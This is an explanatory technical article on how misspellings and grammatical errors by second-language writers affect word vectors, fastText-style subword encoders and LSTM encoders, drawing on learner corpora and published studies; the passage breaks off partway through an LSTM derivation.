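# How spelling and grammar errors by second-language writers affect text encoders and language models

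## What errors do second-language writers make, and why might they trouble a text encoder?

A text encoder is a trained model that turns a word, sentence or longer text into one or more vectors (lists of numbers). Other software uses these vectors for tasks such as grading essays, sorting complaints, translating letters and finding answers to questions. Some of the text comes from second-language (L2) writers, also called learners or non-native writers, who are writing in a language other than their first. L2 writers are numerous online. *Bi-Phone* (Gupta, Sai and colleagues, 2023) notes that over 60% of websites are in English, though only around 16% of the world's people speak it. L2 writers misspell words and break grammatical rules in ways that are uncommon in edited prose, and researchers have tried to measure how much these errors reduce accuracy.

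An encoder splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a stored vector for each. Then, in a step called composition, it combines the vectors so that the result for a sentence depends on which words stand together and in what order. A task model, often a small classifier, turns the result into a score or a label. Developers usually train the encoder on a large body of general text (BERT, a widely used encoder, learned from 16 gigabytes of English) and then adapt it to the task. Yin, Long and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* that developers who follow this practice usually assume clean text in both training and testing.

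L2 errors could cause problems when an encoder looks up a vector for each word or when it combines those vectors. A misspelled word may have no stored vector, so the encoder needs a substitute. The error-detection system in *Auxiliary Objectives for Neural Error Detection Models* (2017), for example, used a single vector for every word unseen in training. An unfamiliar construction may disrupt the combining step even when each word in it has a good vector.

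### Kinds of error

The spelling examples in the table come from *Patterns of misspellings in L2 and L1 English* (2015) by Flor, Futagi and colleagues. The word-choice example comes from *Tracing L1 Interference in English Learner Writing Using a Longitudinal Corpus* (2025) by Acharya, Liebl and colleagues. The others come from *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of Learner English* (2013) by Dahlmeier, Ng and Wu.

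| Kind of error | As written | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Non-word spelling error | businees | business |
| Real-word spelling error | they | then |
| Article | in non-medical situation | in a non-medical situation |
| Preposition | invested heavily on | invested heavily in |
| Verb form | after he growing up | after he grows up |
| Agreement | the boy play soccer | the boy plays soccer |
| Noun number | for medical reason | for medical reasons |
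| Word choice | experiment | experience |
| Word order | why can not we choose | why can we not choose |

A non-word error is a misspelling that is not a word of the language, so the encoder may fail to find a vector for it. A real-word error is a misspelling that matches another word, so the encoder retrieves the wrong word's vector. For the encoder, this makes it more like a grammatical error. Which misspellings count as real words depends on the word list. Flor and colleagues counted "hince" for "hence" as a real-word error because their dictionaries included the surname Hince. An encoder has its own vocabulary, which may divide the errors differently.

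Misspellings are much more often non-words than real words. Flor and colleagues studied 3,000 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants. Neither test offers a spell-checker. Annotators found 26,412 misspellings, or 2.74% of all words. Of these, 80% were single non-words and 13% were single real words. The 13% figure is probably too low, because at that stage the annotators had instructions to search exhaustively only for non-words.

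Dahlmeier and colleagues built NUCLE, a corpus of essays by students at the National University of Singapore. Its largest error category was wrong collocations, idioms and prepositions, with 15.7% of all annotations, and most of these were prepositions. Redundant words, many of them needless articles, made up 13.7%, and errors in articles and other determiners a further 12.9%. Spelling, punctuation and capitalisation together made up only 7.1%.

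### Learner corpora and their corrections

A learner corpus is a collection of texts by L2 writers, often with the errors marked and corrected. One example, NUCLE, holds 1,414 essays, about 1.2 million words, which ten English instructors annotated using 27 error categories. Two other English corpora are common in this research, and *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains* (Flachs, Lacroix and colleagues, 2020) describes both. FCE contains 1,244 texts by candidates for the First Certificate in English, an upper-intermediate exam. W&I+LOCNESS combines 3,600 texts from Write & Improve, a website that gives learners automatic feedback, with 100 essays by native English students. Its learner texts are labelled by proficiency level as A (beginner), B (intermediate) or C (advanced). A newer release, *The Write & Improve Corpus 2024*, includes the successive drafts of 766 users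 with 22 first languages.

Each of these corpora pairs the learner's sentence with a corrected version. In an example that Yin and colleagues take from NUCLE, "Will the child blame the parents after he growing up?" is paired with the same sentence with "grows" in place of "growing". These pairs are useful for testing encoders because the two versions differ only in the error. A researcher can pass both through the same encoder and attribute any change in the output to that error.

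That reasoning holds only where the correctors changed as little as possible, as the annotators of NUCLE and FCE did. But for *JFLEG* (2017), correctors rewrote whole sentences for fluency, so the pairs can differ in style as well as correctness, which makes a change in the encoder's output harder to interpret.

### How common the errors are

Published error rates for learner writing vary a good deal, even for a single corpus. For NUCLE, Yin and colleagues report errors in about 6% of tokens. Dahlmeier and colleagues report 3.82 errors per 100 tokens, but they count annotations, and one annotation can cover several words.

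In *Grammatical Error Correction in Low-Resource Scenarios*, Náplava and Straka (2019) measured the error rates of seven corpora by aligning each original sentence with its correction and calculating the share of alignment links that were insertions, deletions or replacements. The rate was 6.6% for NUCLE, 11.5% for FCE, 11.8% for W&I+LOCNESS and 14.1% for Lang-8, a large collection with corrections by volunteers on a language-learning site. It was 16.8% for German learner texts, 21.4% for Czech and 6.4% for Russian. A rule of thumb of 10 to 20% therefore fits four of the seven corpora.

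NUCLE's essays were course assignments that students could spell-check at home, whereas FCE's writers were sitting an exam. Dahlmeier and colleagues think this is the most likely reason for FCE's higher error rate, and add that its writers may also have been less proficient. But how strictly annotators mark errors must matter too. *Approaching Neural Grammatical Error Correction as a Low-Resource Machine Translation Task* (2018) contrasts the 6% error rate in NUCLE with about 15% in the test set of a 2013 competition, whose texts are from the same domain.

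Annotators do in fact differ widely. Dahlmeier and colleagues had pairs of instructors mark the same 96 essays and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Pr(a) − Pr(e)) / (1 − Pr(e))

Here Pr(a) is the share of tokens on which two annotators agree, and Pr(e) is the share on which they would agree by chance. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The instructors averaged 0.39 on whether a word was wrong, so a measured error rate depends partly on who marks the errors. They agreed better on the type of error (0.55) once both had marked the word.

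Errors are also unevenly distributed, which averages don't show. About 58% of NUCLE's sentences contain no marked errors. The most common number of errors in an essay is 15, but the mean is 33 and the maximum is 194.

Flachs and colleagues provide the best comparison across levels of proficiency, because they classified the corrections in every corpus with the same program. The table gives their rounded counts per 10,000 tokens. "Websites" are randomly sampled pages from general domains such as .com and .org, written by both native and non-native authors.

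| Error type | FCE | W&I A | W&I B | W&I C | Native students | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | 177 | 300 | 203 | 79 | 20 | 23 |
| Determiner | 149 | 159 | 124 | 66 | 16 | 21 |
| Preposition | 114 | 137 | 114 | 65 | 28 | 16 |
| Noun | 105 | 140 | 89 | 50 | 32 | 20 |
| Spelling | 108 | 79 | 36 | 16 | 51 | 4 |
| All types | 1,085 | 1,561 | 1,051 | 504 | 401 | 209 |

Beginners make about three times as many errors as advanced learners. An experiment that corrupts 15% of tokens has an error rate similar to that of beginners' writing and more than twice that of NUCLE. Native students misspelled words three times as often as advanced learners did, but made only a quarter as many errors with verbs and determiners. (More than a third of the native students' errors were in punctuation, which the table leaves out.) On these figures, grammar errors are much more characteristic of L2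 writing than spelling errors are, at least above beginner level. The spelling comparison should be treated with some caution because the learners were using a website that gives feedback on errors.

### Spelling, proficiency and first language

A larger study of spelling alone also finds low error rates, with some sharp differences between groups. In *Identifying and analyzing noisy spelling errors in a second language corpus*, Juffs and Naismith (2025) examined 5,774 texts, totalling 1.8 million words, by students in an intensive English programme between about 2007 and 2012. The students spoke Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Spanish as their first language and were in classes at three levels, from low-intermediate to advanced. A program counted a word as misspelled if it was missing from a large English word list, to which the researchers had added names and loanwords.

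They divided the number of errors in each text by its length, multiplied by 100 and rounded to a whole number. Most texts scored zero, so an ordinary regression would have fitted badly, and they used a hurdle model instead. One part of the model estimates whether a text has any errors, and the other estimates how many there are in texts that have some.

About 79% of the texts scored zero for errors. Among Arabic speakers, the share rose from 61.2% at the lowest level to 77% at the middle level and 85.2% at the highest. Chinese speakers started higher, at 76.5%, and improved less, to 82% and then 84.2%. An Arabic speaker's odds of producing a text with any errors fell to 0.47 times their starting value at the middle level and 0.27 times at the highest. For Chinese speakers, the model's coefficients imply about 0.72 and 0.61. Japanese and Korean speakers improved steadily. Spanish speakers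 improved at the middle level but did worse again at the highest, though that last result is based on only 75 texts.

In texts that contained errors, the number of errors did not vary reliably with proficiency. It varied with first language only at the lowest level, where Arabic speakers made more errors than Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers. Automatic vocabulary scoring may ignore words it cannot recognise, so these low-level Arabic speakers stood to lose the most credit. Juffs and Naismith still found the results fairly reassuring for such scoring, because no group above the lowest level stood to lose much.

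These rates are best read as lower bounds because the students had spell-checkers and the program missed every real-word error, such as "hem" for "him". Rounding also turned rates below 0.5 errors per 100 words into zero, so a 300-word text with one misspelling counted as error-free. In the test essays that Flor and colleagues studied, TOEFL candidates had no spell-checker and misspelled about 3.4% of their words.

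Misspellings often reflect the writer's first language. Arabic script leaves many vowels unwritten, and Arabic speakers in Juffs and Naismith's corpus wrote "evry" and "cmfortable". Arabic also has no "p" sound, which explains "laptob". Japanese and Korean speakers tended to add a vowel between consonants, as in "toraditional" and "zebara". These attributions rest on one experienced teacher's reading of the errors, not on a statistical test, and some of the misspellings may be typos.

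Grammar and vocabulary also carry over. Russian has no articles, and Russian speakers often leave them out in English. *RILEC* (2026), a study of Russian speakers' essays, describes subtler errors. Russian allows the present tense for describing a graph of past data, so a student writes "In 1999 the share decreases". Russian also puts the noun in the plural after a number, which leads to "$5 billions". In the example from Acharya and colleagues, the Vietnamese speaker who wrote "experiment" for "experience" was thinking of a single Vietnamese word that covers both. All the words in these sentences are ordinary English, so an encoder will have a vector for each, and any trouble has to come from how the words are combined.

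### Learners' errors and typing slips

A fluent typist who writes "teh" knows how to spell "the" but has hit the keys in the wrong order. Learners make such slips too, but many of their errors reflect what they do not yet know, and these tend to fall on different words from native speakers' errors. In the GRE essays that Flor and colleagues studied, the words that native speakers misspelled averaged 8.9 letters, against 8.1 for non-native speakers, and were rarer on average. However, among writers with the same essay score, native and non-native misspellings were equally far from the intended word.

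It is also hard to tell whether an individual error is a slip or a gap in knowledge. Acharya and colleagues had GPT-4o, a large language model, label the errors in students' essays, then measured the distance between the wrong key and the right key on a standard keyboard. Grammatical errors, word-choice errors and wrong or missing vowels involved larger distances than typing slips did. Doubled consonants and phonetic spellings did not, so keyboard distance cannot be used to distinguish them from slips. Tests that imitate learners by swapping neighbouring keys at random therefore reproduce some learner misspellings well and miss others altogether.

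An encoder's training text may or may not include such misspellings. Gupta and colleagues built a program that predicts how speakers of a given language will misspell English words by sound, such as "thay" for "they" by Hindi speakers. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for the Hindi-style forms. Among 31.8 million sentences with at least one word not in an English dictionary, about 362,000 contained a likely match, and human raters confirmed about 70% of the matches they checked. The search covered unfiltered pages, but developers generally train on a much cleaner version of the archive, which would give an encoder fewer chances to learn what "thay" stands for.

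## How does a misspelling lose its word vector, and can its letters restore it?

An encoder can learn what "thay" stands for only if it has somewhere to store what it learns. Until about 2018, most encoders kept one vector for each word, in a table that a program such as word2vec or GloVe compiled from a large body of text. Most language models now use tokens that can be pieces of words, so the methods described here are mostly of historical interest. But they are the simplest example of how one wrong letter can remove a word's meaning from an encoder's input.

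### Looking up a word

word2vec's skip-gram method works through a text and adjusts each word's vector until the vector is good at predicting the words nearby. Words that occur in similar contexts therefore end up with similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

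Spelling plays no part in this training. "Colourful" is just the label of one row in the table, and "coulorful" would label another row with no connection to it. The finished encoder usually converts the words of a sentence to lower case and searches the table for an exact match for each one.

If the encoder has no vector for a misspelled word, it uses a fallback, often a single "unknown" vector shared by all missing words. Riordan, Flor and Pugh (2019), in *How to account for mispellings* [sic], used such a vector in a system for grading exam answers and gave it random starting values. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, used a vector of zeros when they tested word2vec on words it had no vector for. The encoder can also leave the word out. This gives the same result as a zero vector if the encoder simply adds up its word vectors,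 but in a network that processes words in order, a zero vector still takes up a step.

Whichever fallback a developer chooses, the word's identity is lost. *The record is part of the task* (2026), a comparison of classifiers for maintenance, safety and recall reports, points out that when the table of word vectors is fixed, two reports that differ only in words outside it are identical inputs. Training therefore cannot teach a classifier to tell them apart.

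In the same work, a classifier scored 0.049 higher in macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight) at labelling repair actions with a specialised set of vectors than with GloVe. Masking the words that only the specialised set contained accounted for 0.028 of the difference, although this figure ranged from 0.005 to 0.042 between training runs. The words were masked because GloVe lacked them, whether or not they were misspelled, so the result is about missing vocabulary in general.

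### A worked example

*Detecting Off-topic Responses to Visual Prompts* (Rei, 2017) describes a system that judges whether a learner's answer is about a given photograph. The paper quotes one learner who wrote that "everything seems so coulorful and adventurous". *Sentence Similarity Measures for Fine-Grained Estimation of Topical Relevance in Learner Essays* (Rei and Cummins, 2016) describes a related system that compares a learner's sentences with the essay question. In both systems, a low similarity score suggests that the writer has strayed from the topic.

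Suppose an encoder has vectors of only two numbers and represents a sentence by adding up its word vectors. Let the topic be colour, with the direction (0, 1), and let the words have these vectors:

- everything = (1, 0)
- seems = (1, 0)
- colourful = (0, 2)

"Everything seems colourful" then has the vector (2, 2), and its cosine with the topic is 2 / √8, or 0.71. If the learner writes "coulorful" and the encoder drops the word, the sum is (2, 0) and the cosine falls to 0, as if the sentence had nothing to do with colour.

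Giving all unknown words the same vector would not fix this, because that vector doesn't depend on which word the learner meant. If it were (1, 1), the sum would be (3, 1) and the cosine 0.32, but the cosine would be −0.32 if it were (1, −1).

The example is extreme because only one word indicates the topic. In a longer answer, other words on the same topic would make up for some of the loss.

### Three cases

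"Coulorful" is a non-word with no entry, and the fallbacks are meant for such cases. With a real-word error, such as "see" for "sea", the look-up succeeds, so there is no sign of a problem. This may do more harm than a missing vector, because the sentence gains a wrong meaning as well as losing the right one.

A common misspelling may have its own word vector because it appeared in the training text. *Query Spelling Correction using Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (Lahmann, 2024) shows GloVe vectors for "experiance", "garantee" and "realy", among others. A word usually has to appear a minimum number of times to get a vector. Bojanowski and colleagues kept only words that appeared at least five times in their training text. Whether a misspelling has a vector therefore depends on how many other people have made the same mistake. "Experiance" is likely to appear often enough in a large sample of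 the web, but a form such as "toraditional", which reflects the sound system of a particular first language, is less likely to.

### The working vocabulary

A pretrained table can be very large; one GloVe file has 2,196,017 entries, according to Lahmann's slides on the same project. But a developer may keep only a small part of such a table, and then the size of the original file is a poor guide to which words the encoder can handle.

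Rei's system, for example, was trained on 145,000 captions for 29,000 photographs. Its vocabulary contained the words that occurred at least twice in those captions, plus one token for everything else. Rei initialized the word vectors from a pretrained word2vec table, but this helped only the words in the vocabulary. "Coulorful" would have needed to appear at least twice in the captions to get its own vector. The same applies to correctly spelled words that are rare in captions, so some of the trouble in such a system comes from the narrow training text rather than the learners' spelling.

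Rei wrote that spelling mistakes kept the model from fully using word embeddings, and suggested character-based input as future work. The remark comes from a description of the data, not from an experiment that compared misspelled answers with corrected ones.

### How many misspellings have a vector?

In *Towards Robust Word Embeddings for Noisy Texts*, Doval, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2019) trained word2vec on 3.3 billion tokens of web text and tweets. They didn't clean the text, so unusual spellings stayed in the training data. They then tested the model on variants from two dictionaries of non-standard spellings in tweets. Of the distinct variants in the test, 48.77% had no vector.

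The figure doesn't come from learner text, so it could be too high or too low for learners. Tweet spellings such as "frnd" are often shared by many people, which makes them more likely to pass a frequency threshold than one learner's guess at a long word. But the dictionaries also contain odd forms that learners would rarely produce. A table compiled from edited text would presumably cover fewer misspellings of either kind.

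Training word vectors on the writers' own text can give some misspellings a useful vector. Zhang and Litman (2019), in *Word Embedding for Response-To-Text Assessment of Evidence*, studied essays by American pupils in grades 4 to 8 about a project to end poverty in a Kenyan village. About one pupil in ten wrote "proverty". Vectors trained on the essays matched this form to "poverty", but off-the-shelf vectors trained on a corpus thousands of times larger did not.

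The effect on grading was mixed. Zhang and Litman measured agreement with human graders by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements. Replacing exact word matching with the essay-trained vectors raised agreement from 0.628 to 0.682 for the younger pupils but lowered it from 0.599 to 0.583 for the older pupils. The vectors also matched synonyms and different tenses, so the improvement is not due to spelling alone.

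### How good is a misspelling's own vector?

Nguyen and Grieve (2020), in *Do Word Embeddings Capture Spelling Variation?*, provide the most detailed answer. They trained word vectors separately on 14.1 million tweets from the London area and 269 million Reddit comments, and compared 794 pairs of spellings covering seven kinds of variation. The table gives the average cosine between the two vectors in a pair, and includes three kinds of reference pair for comparison. fastText uses a word's letters as well as its contexts.

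| Kind of pair | Example | Skip-gram | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| British and American | flavour, flavor | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Common misspelling | existance, existence | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Swapped letters | myslef, myself | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Neighbouring key | intetesting, interesting | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Dropped "g" | goin, going | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Missing vowels | grl, girl | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Lengthening | andddddd, and | 0.46 | 0.52 |
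| *Reference: singular and plural* | car, cars | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| *Reference: verb and "-ing" form* | ask, asking | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| *Reference: random words* | | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Skip-gram training does not use a word's letters, yet it placed common misspellings about as close to the correct form as American spellings are to British ones. This makes sense if people use "existance" in the same contexts as "existence". Deliberate variants such as "goin" were further from their standard forms, and Nguyen and Grieve suggest that people use them in more specific contexts.

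Even when a misspelling's vector has a cosine of 0.71 with the correct spelling's vector, the sentence can lose much of its similarity to the topic. In the worked example, a vector for "coulorful" at that angle to "colourful", on the side nearer the other two words, would be about (1.4, 1.4). The sentence's cosine with the topic would then be 0.38, about half its value with the correct spelling. In Nguyen and Grieve's skip-gram vectors, the nearest neighbour of a common misspelling was the correct form in 57% of the Reddit tests and 63% of the Twitter tests.

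These results cover only misspellings that occur reasonably often in the data. Nguyen and Grieve included a pair of spellings only if both occurred at least 20 times in each dataset, and their common misspellings came from a dictionary publisher's list of 76.

Even frequent variants can have poor vectors. For *Evaluating Informal-Domain Word Representations With UrbanDictionary*, Saphra and Lopez (2016) collected 620 variants that are reasonably frequent on Twitter and that UrbanDictionary, an online slang dictionary, describes as spellings of other words. In GloVe vectors trained on 121 gigabytes of tweets, the standard form was the closest formal word for only 11% of the variants, and among the closest 20 for 24%. Part of the difference from Nguyen and Grieve's figures must come from the word list, which mixes misspellings such as "neice" with slang such as "suxx". Some pairs on the list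 are also doubtful. For example, "tarp" is listed as a spelling of "trap", so the test counted "tarpaulin" as a wrong answer.

Doval and colleagues note that a variant may also end up far from the standard word because the words around it are often non-standard too. "Friend" appears in phrases like "that's my best friend", but "frnd" appears in "dats my bst frnd", so the two words share fewer neighbours than their meanings would suggest.

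This displacement seems to be partly regular. Lahmann tested Ed Rushton's suggestion that misspellings in GloVe lie in roughly the same direction from their correct forms, so that adding one "correction vector" to a misspelling leads to the right word. A table of corrections built this way repaired more real search queries than it spoiled, though it did worse than the correctors in Google and Bing. The pattern may not be general, however. When Nguyen and Grieve used the difference between one misspelling and its correction to correct another, skip-gram's success rate rose from 57% to 88% on Reddit but fell from 63% to 54% on Twitter, where they had much less text.

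### Building a vector from letters

The methods so far can do nothing for a form that the training text lacked. fastText, which Bojanowski and colleagues developed at Facebook, can build a vector for any string. It breaks each word into n-grams, which are sequences of n letters, with n from 3 to 6. It first adds the markers < and > to the ends of the word, so that a prefix or suffix differs from the same letters in the middle. With n = 3, "where" gives:

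<wh, whe, her, ere, re>

Each n-gram g has its own vector z_g, and the vector of a word w is the sum over its set of n-grams, G_w:

u_w = Σ z_g, for all g in G_w

For words in the vocabulary, the set of n-grams also includes the whole word. Training is the same as in skip-gram, except that the sum of these vectors predicts the nearby words. To save memory, a hashing function assigns the n-grams to two million slots, so some unrelated n-grams share a vector. *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (2017) gives a later version of the formula, which adds the whole word's vector to the average of its n-gram vectors. A word that was not in the training text has only the n-gram part. The paper mentions misspelled words as a possible use.

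How well this works for a misspelling depends on where the error falls. "Colourful" and "coulorful" each have 30 n-grams of three to six letters, counting the end markers, and they share only seven:

<co, rfu, ful, ul>, rful, ful>, rful>

Six of the seven shared n-grams come from the ending, which also appears in "wonderful" and "cheerful". The n-grams specific to colour, such as "colour", are all lost. The vector for "coulorful" will therefore probably resemble that of an adjective ending in "-ful", with a weaker link to colour. Luckily, this particular misspelling also shares 15 n-grams with the American "colorful".

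Bojanowski and colleagues compared the similarity of word vectors with people's judgements of how similar the words are, using Spearman's rank correlation (here multiplied by 100). On a set of rare English words, fastText scored 46 with zero vectors for unseen words and 47 with n-gram vectors. On one German set, the score rose from 64 to 70. The method was meant for cases like German, which builds long compounds from familiar parts that stay intact when the compound is spelled correctly. The study did not test misspellings, which often break those parts.

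In an example from Facebook AI (2019), fastText did not place "smallest" among the six nearest neighbours of "samallest", which has one extra letter.

### Pulling misspellings towards the correct word

Edizel, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *Misspelling Oblivious Word Embeddings*, added explicit training on misspellings to fastText. Their method, known as MOE, minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

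L_MOE = (1 − α) L_FT + α (|T| / |M|) L_SC

L_FT is fastText's usual loss, based on predicting nearby words. L_SC is a spelling-correction loss, and α balances the two. |T| is the number of words in the training text (4.3 billion, from Wikipedia), and |M| is the number of pairs of a misspelling and its correct form (20 million). Their ratio stops the larger dataset from dominating.

For each pair, the method adds up the n-gram vectors of the misspelling and takes the dot product, s, with the vector of the correct word. The loss includes the term log(1 + e^(−s)), which shrinks as s grows, so training pulls the two together. Similar terms push the misspelling away from words chosen at random. The sum leaves out any vector for the misspelling as a whole, so training can change the misspelling's representation only by adjusting its n-gram vectors. Other misspellings that contain the same letter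 sequences share those vectors and can benefit from the changes.

A program generated the 20 million misspellings. Edizel and colleagues searched Facebook's search logs for queries that people had corrected by hand, and estimated how likely each wrong letter was given the letters before it. The program then used these probabilities to misspell words from Wikipedia.

On a set of common English words, MOE did better than fastText when the number of wrong letters was at least about a quarter of the word's length. With fewer errors or none, it did slightly worse. On rare words, a small α of 0.05 improved the results at every level of misspelling and on correctly spelled words. On 5,910 misspellings from an online service, MOE placed the correct word among the nearest neighbours more often than fastText did. It placed "smallest" among the top three neighbours of "samallest".

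Edizel and colleagues also tested a part-of-speech tagger, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. The table gives its F1 scores, with α = 0.05 for MOE.

| Tagger's training text | Test text | fastText | MOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| Correct | Every word misspelled | 30.5 | 28.5 |
| 10% of words misspelled | Correct | 94.1 | 93.9 |
| 10% of words misspelled | Every word misspelled | 65.7 | 68.9 |

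The choice of word vectors changed the tagger's score by two or three points. Misspelling a tenth of the words in its training text raised its score by 35 points or more, with almost no loss on correct text. So even good vectors for misspellings were of little use to a tagger that had not been trained on any misspelled words. The test is also far from realistic, since no learner misspells every word.

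### Bridge words

Doval and colleagues took a simpler approach that needs no list of misspellings. For each word in the training text, they generated "bridge words" by deleting one letter at a time. "Friend" and "freind" both yield "frind" and "frend". During training, the model learns to predict the original word's neighbors from its bridge words as well. Because "friend" and "freind" share bridge words, their vectors move closer together even if the two never appear in similar contexts.

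Some bridge words are misleading. Deleting the "r" from "friend" gives "fiend", which has a quite different meaning. The objective therefore gives bridge words less influence:

E = E_FT(w, c) + h · λ · Σ E_FT(b_j, c)

Here E_FT is fastText's objective for a word w and a nearby word c, b_j is the bridge word made by deleting letter j, and λ is a weight. The factor h is 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise 0, so some words get no bridge words on a given pass. Doval and colleagues tried four combinations of probability and weight, and the best was a probability of 0.5 with a weight of 0.1. Training took about four times as long as with ordinary fastText.

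Most of the tests used clean datasets with words randomly replaced by variants from the tweet dictionaries. At the lowest setting, each word had a 30% chance of replacement, and "A man is playing a flute" could become "aa wman is playing the flute". The table shows some of the results. The word-similarity scores are rank correlations multiplied by 100, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

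| Test | word2vec | fastText | Bridge words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity, clean | 69.1 | 72.7 | 73.1 |
| Word similarity, noisy | 13.7 | 38.1 | 44.2 |
| Sentiment, clean | 57.9 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| Sentiment, 30% noise | 55.4 | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| Sentiment, 100% noise | 42.8 | 47.0 | 51.1 |
| Question type, clean | 79.4 | 74.8 | 73.4 |
| Question type, 30% noise | 65.6 | 62.5 | 67.5 |
| Question type, 100% noise | 35.0 | 41.8 | 49.5 |
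| Sentiment, real tweets (2013) | 84.3 | 83.3 | 84.8 |

Noise hurt performance on single words far more than on sentences. word2vec's score for word similarity collapsed, while its accuracy on sentiment fell by only 2.5 points at 30% noise. Doval and colleagues attribute the difference to context, since a sentence usually contains other words that have vectors. Question classification was more sensitive than sentiment, losing almost 14 points. Even the lowest noise setting is far above the 3.4% of words that TOEFL candidates misspelled.

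fastText did better than word2vec on text that a program had heavily corrupted, as expected of a method that uses letters. But it did slightly worse than word2vec on all four sets of real tweets that Doval and colleagues tested. Bridge words did best on all four sets, but beat word2vec by no more than a point. An advantage on artificially corrupted text may therefore shrink or disappear on text that people wrote.

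### Letters and real answers

None of these tests of fastText, MOE or bridge words used text written by language learners. The misspellings came from search logs, an online service or tweet dictionaries, or were generated by a program.

In *The Influence of Spelling Errors on Content Scoring Performance*, Horbach, Ding and Zesch (2017) studied ASAP, a collection of short exam answers by American high-school students. They found that scoring methods that used letter sequences as well as whole words were robust to misspellings, up to the rate found in the collection. The letter sequences may explain this, but misspellings at that rate may do little harm anyway.

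Riordan and colleagues tested whether letters help by taking a neural network that used GloVe vectors and the shared unknown vector, then adding a second network that read each word letter by letter. They compared the two versions on ASAP, where about 4% of words were misspelled, and on two larger collections. Adding letters raised the quadratic weighted kappa with human graders from 0.756 to 0.760 on ASAP, from 0.776 to 0.780 on answers from school classrooms, and from 0.508 to 0.512 on long answers by adults.

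Riordan and colleagues found no significant relationship between the number of misspellings in an answer and the gain from adding letters in any of the three collections. If the letters had been helping the network to recognise misspelled words, the gain should have been larger on answers with more misspellings. The letters probably helped in another way, such as by providing information about word endings. In all three collections, correcting the spelling before scoring led to higher agreement than adding letters did.

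The study counted only non-words as misspellings, so it offers no evidence on real-word errors. fastText doesn't help with those errors either, because "see" has the same well-trained vector even when the writer meant "sea". The writers were American school students and adults who were typically proficient in English, so the results may not apply to misspellings that follow the sounds of another language, such as "toraditional".

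## What does an unfamiliar grammatical error do to a recurrent encoder?

In a phrase such as "after he growing up", from NUCLE, the look-up finds a vector for every word. The encoder then has to combine the vectors of four words that seldom appear in that sequence in edited text.

Many encoders of the 2010s used a recurrent network to combine word representations. A recurrent network processes the words in order and updates a single running state after each one. The best-known kind is the long short-term memory network (LSTM).

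### One state for the whole sentence

Let x(n) be the vector of the nth word and h(n) the state after that word. An LSTM also keeps a second vector, the cell c(n), which serves as its memory. At each word it computes:

- input gate: i(n) = σ(W_i x(n) + R_i h(n−1) + b_i)
- forget gate: f(n) = σ(W_f x(n) + R_f h(n−1) + b_f)
- output gate: o(n) = σ(W_o x(n) + R_o h(n−1) + b_o)
- candidate: g(n) = tanh(W_g x(n) + R_g h(n−1) + b_g)
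- cell: c(n) = f(n) ⊙ c(n−1) + i(n) ⊙ g(n)
- state: h(n) = o(n) ⊙ tanh(c(n))

Training sets the weights W and R and the constants b. The function σ squeezes any number to between 0 and 1, tanh squeezes it to between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors position by position. A gate is therefore a list of numbers between 0 and 1, each of which scales down another number. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell to keep, the input gate sets how much of the new candidate to add, and the output gate sets how much of the cell to pass to the state.

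In some versions, the gates also depend on the cell. In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) compared eight LSTM variants on speech, handwriting and music. None was significantly better than the standard version, and the forget gate was one of the two parts that mattered most.

Each state depends on the one before, so the state after the last word depends on every word in the sentence. Many encoders use this last state as the sentence's vector. Some encoders also run a second LSTM from right to left, or take the largest value in each dimension across all the states.

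### A worked example

A much simpler unit shows how an error travels through the running state. It has one number as its state, starts at 0, and always keeps half of the old state:

h(n) = 0.5h(n−1) + x(n)

For the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4, the state goes from 1 to 2.5 to 4.25 to 6.125. The table compares this with three faulty versions of the same "sentence", and with an encoder that just adds up its inputs.

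| Inputs | Change | Final state | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | None | 6.125 | 10 |
| 1, 0, 3, 4 | Second input replaced by 0 | 5.625 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | Second input omitted | 5.75 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | Second and third inputs swapped | 5.875 | 10 |

The unit halves each input once for every later step, so for the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 the final state is 0.125 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 4. Replacing the second input with 0 removes 0.25 × 2, or 0.5. Omitting it removes the same amount, but the first input is then halved one time fewer, which adds back 0.125. Swapping the 2 and the 3 exchanges their weights.

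The first change resembles a misspelled word with a zero vector, the second a missing article, and the third a word-order error such as "why can not we choose". Word-order errors don't affect a plain sum, but it also gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same vector. An encoder that gives those two sentences different vectors has to be sensitive to word order, so word-order errors affect it too.

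The position of the error also matters. Lowering the second input by 1 lowers the final state by 0.25, but lowering the last input by 1 lowers it by 1. In a unit like this, the effect of an early error has mostly faded by the end of the sentence.

### Damping and amplification

An LSTM does not keep a fixed half of its old state. Its gates depend on the current word and on the previous state, and the error has changed that state. Let c be the cell for the correct sentence and c′ the cell for the faulty one, with the same marks for the gates. At a later word that both sentences share, the gap between the cells is:

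c′(n) − c(n) = f(n) ⊙ [c′(n−1) − c(n−1)] + [f′(n) − f(n)] ⊙ c′(n−1) + [i′(n) ⊙ g′(n) − i(n) ⊙ g(n)]

The first term is the old gap, which always shrinks because the forget gate is below 1. The other two terms come from changes in the gates and the candidate, and they can cancel the old gap or add to it.

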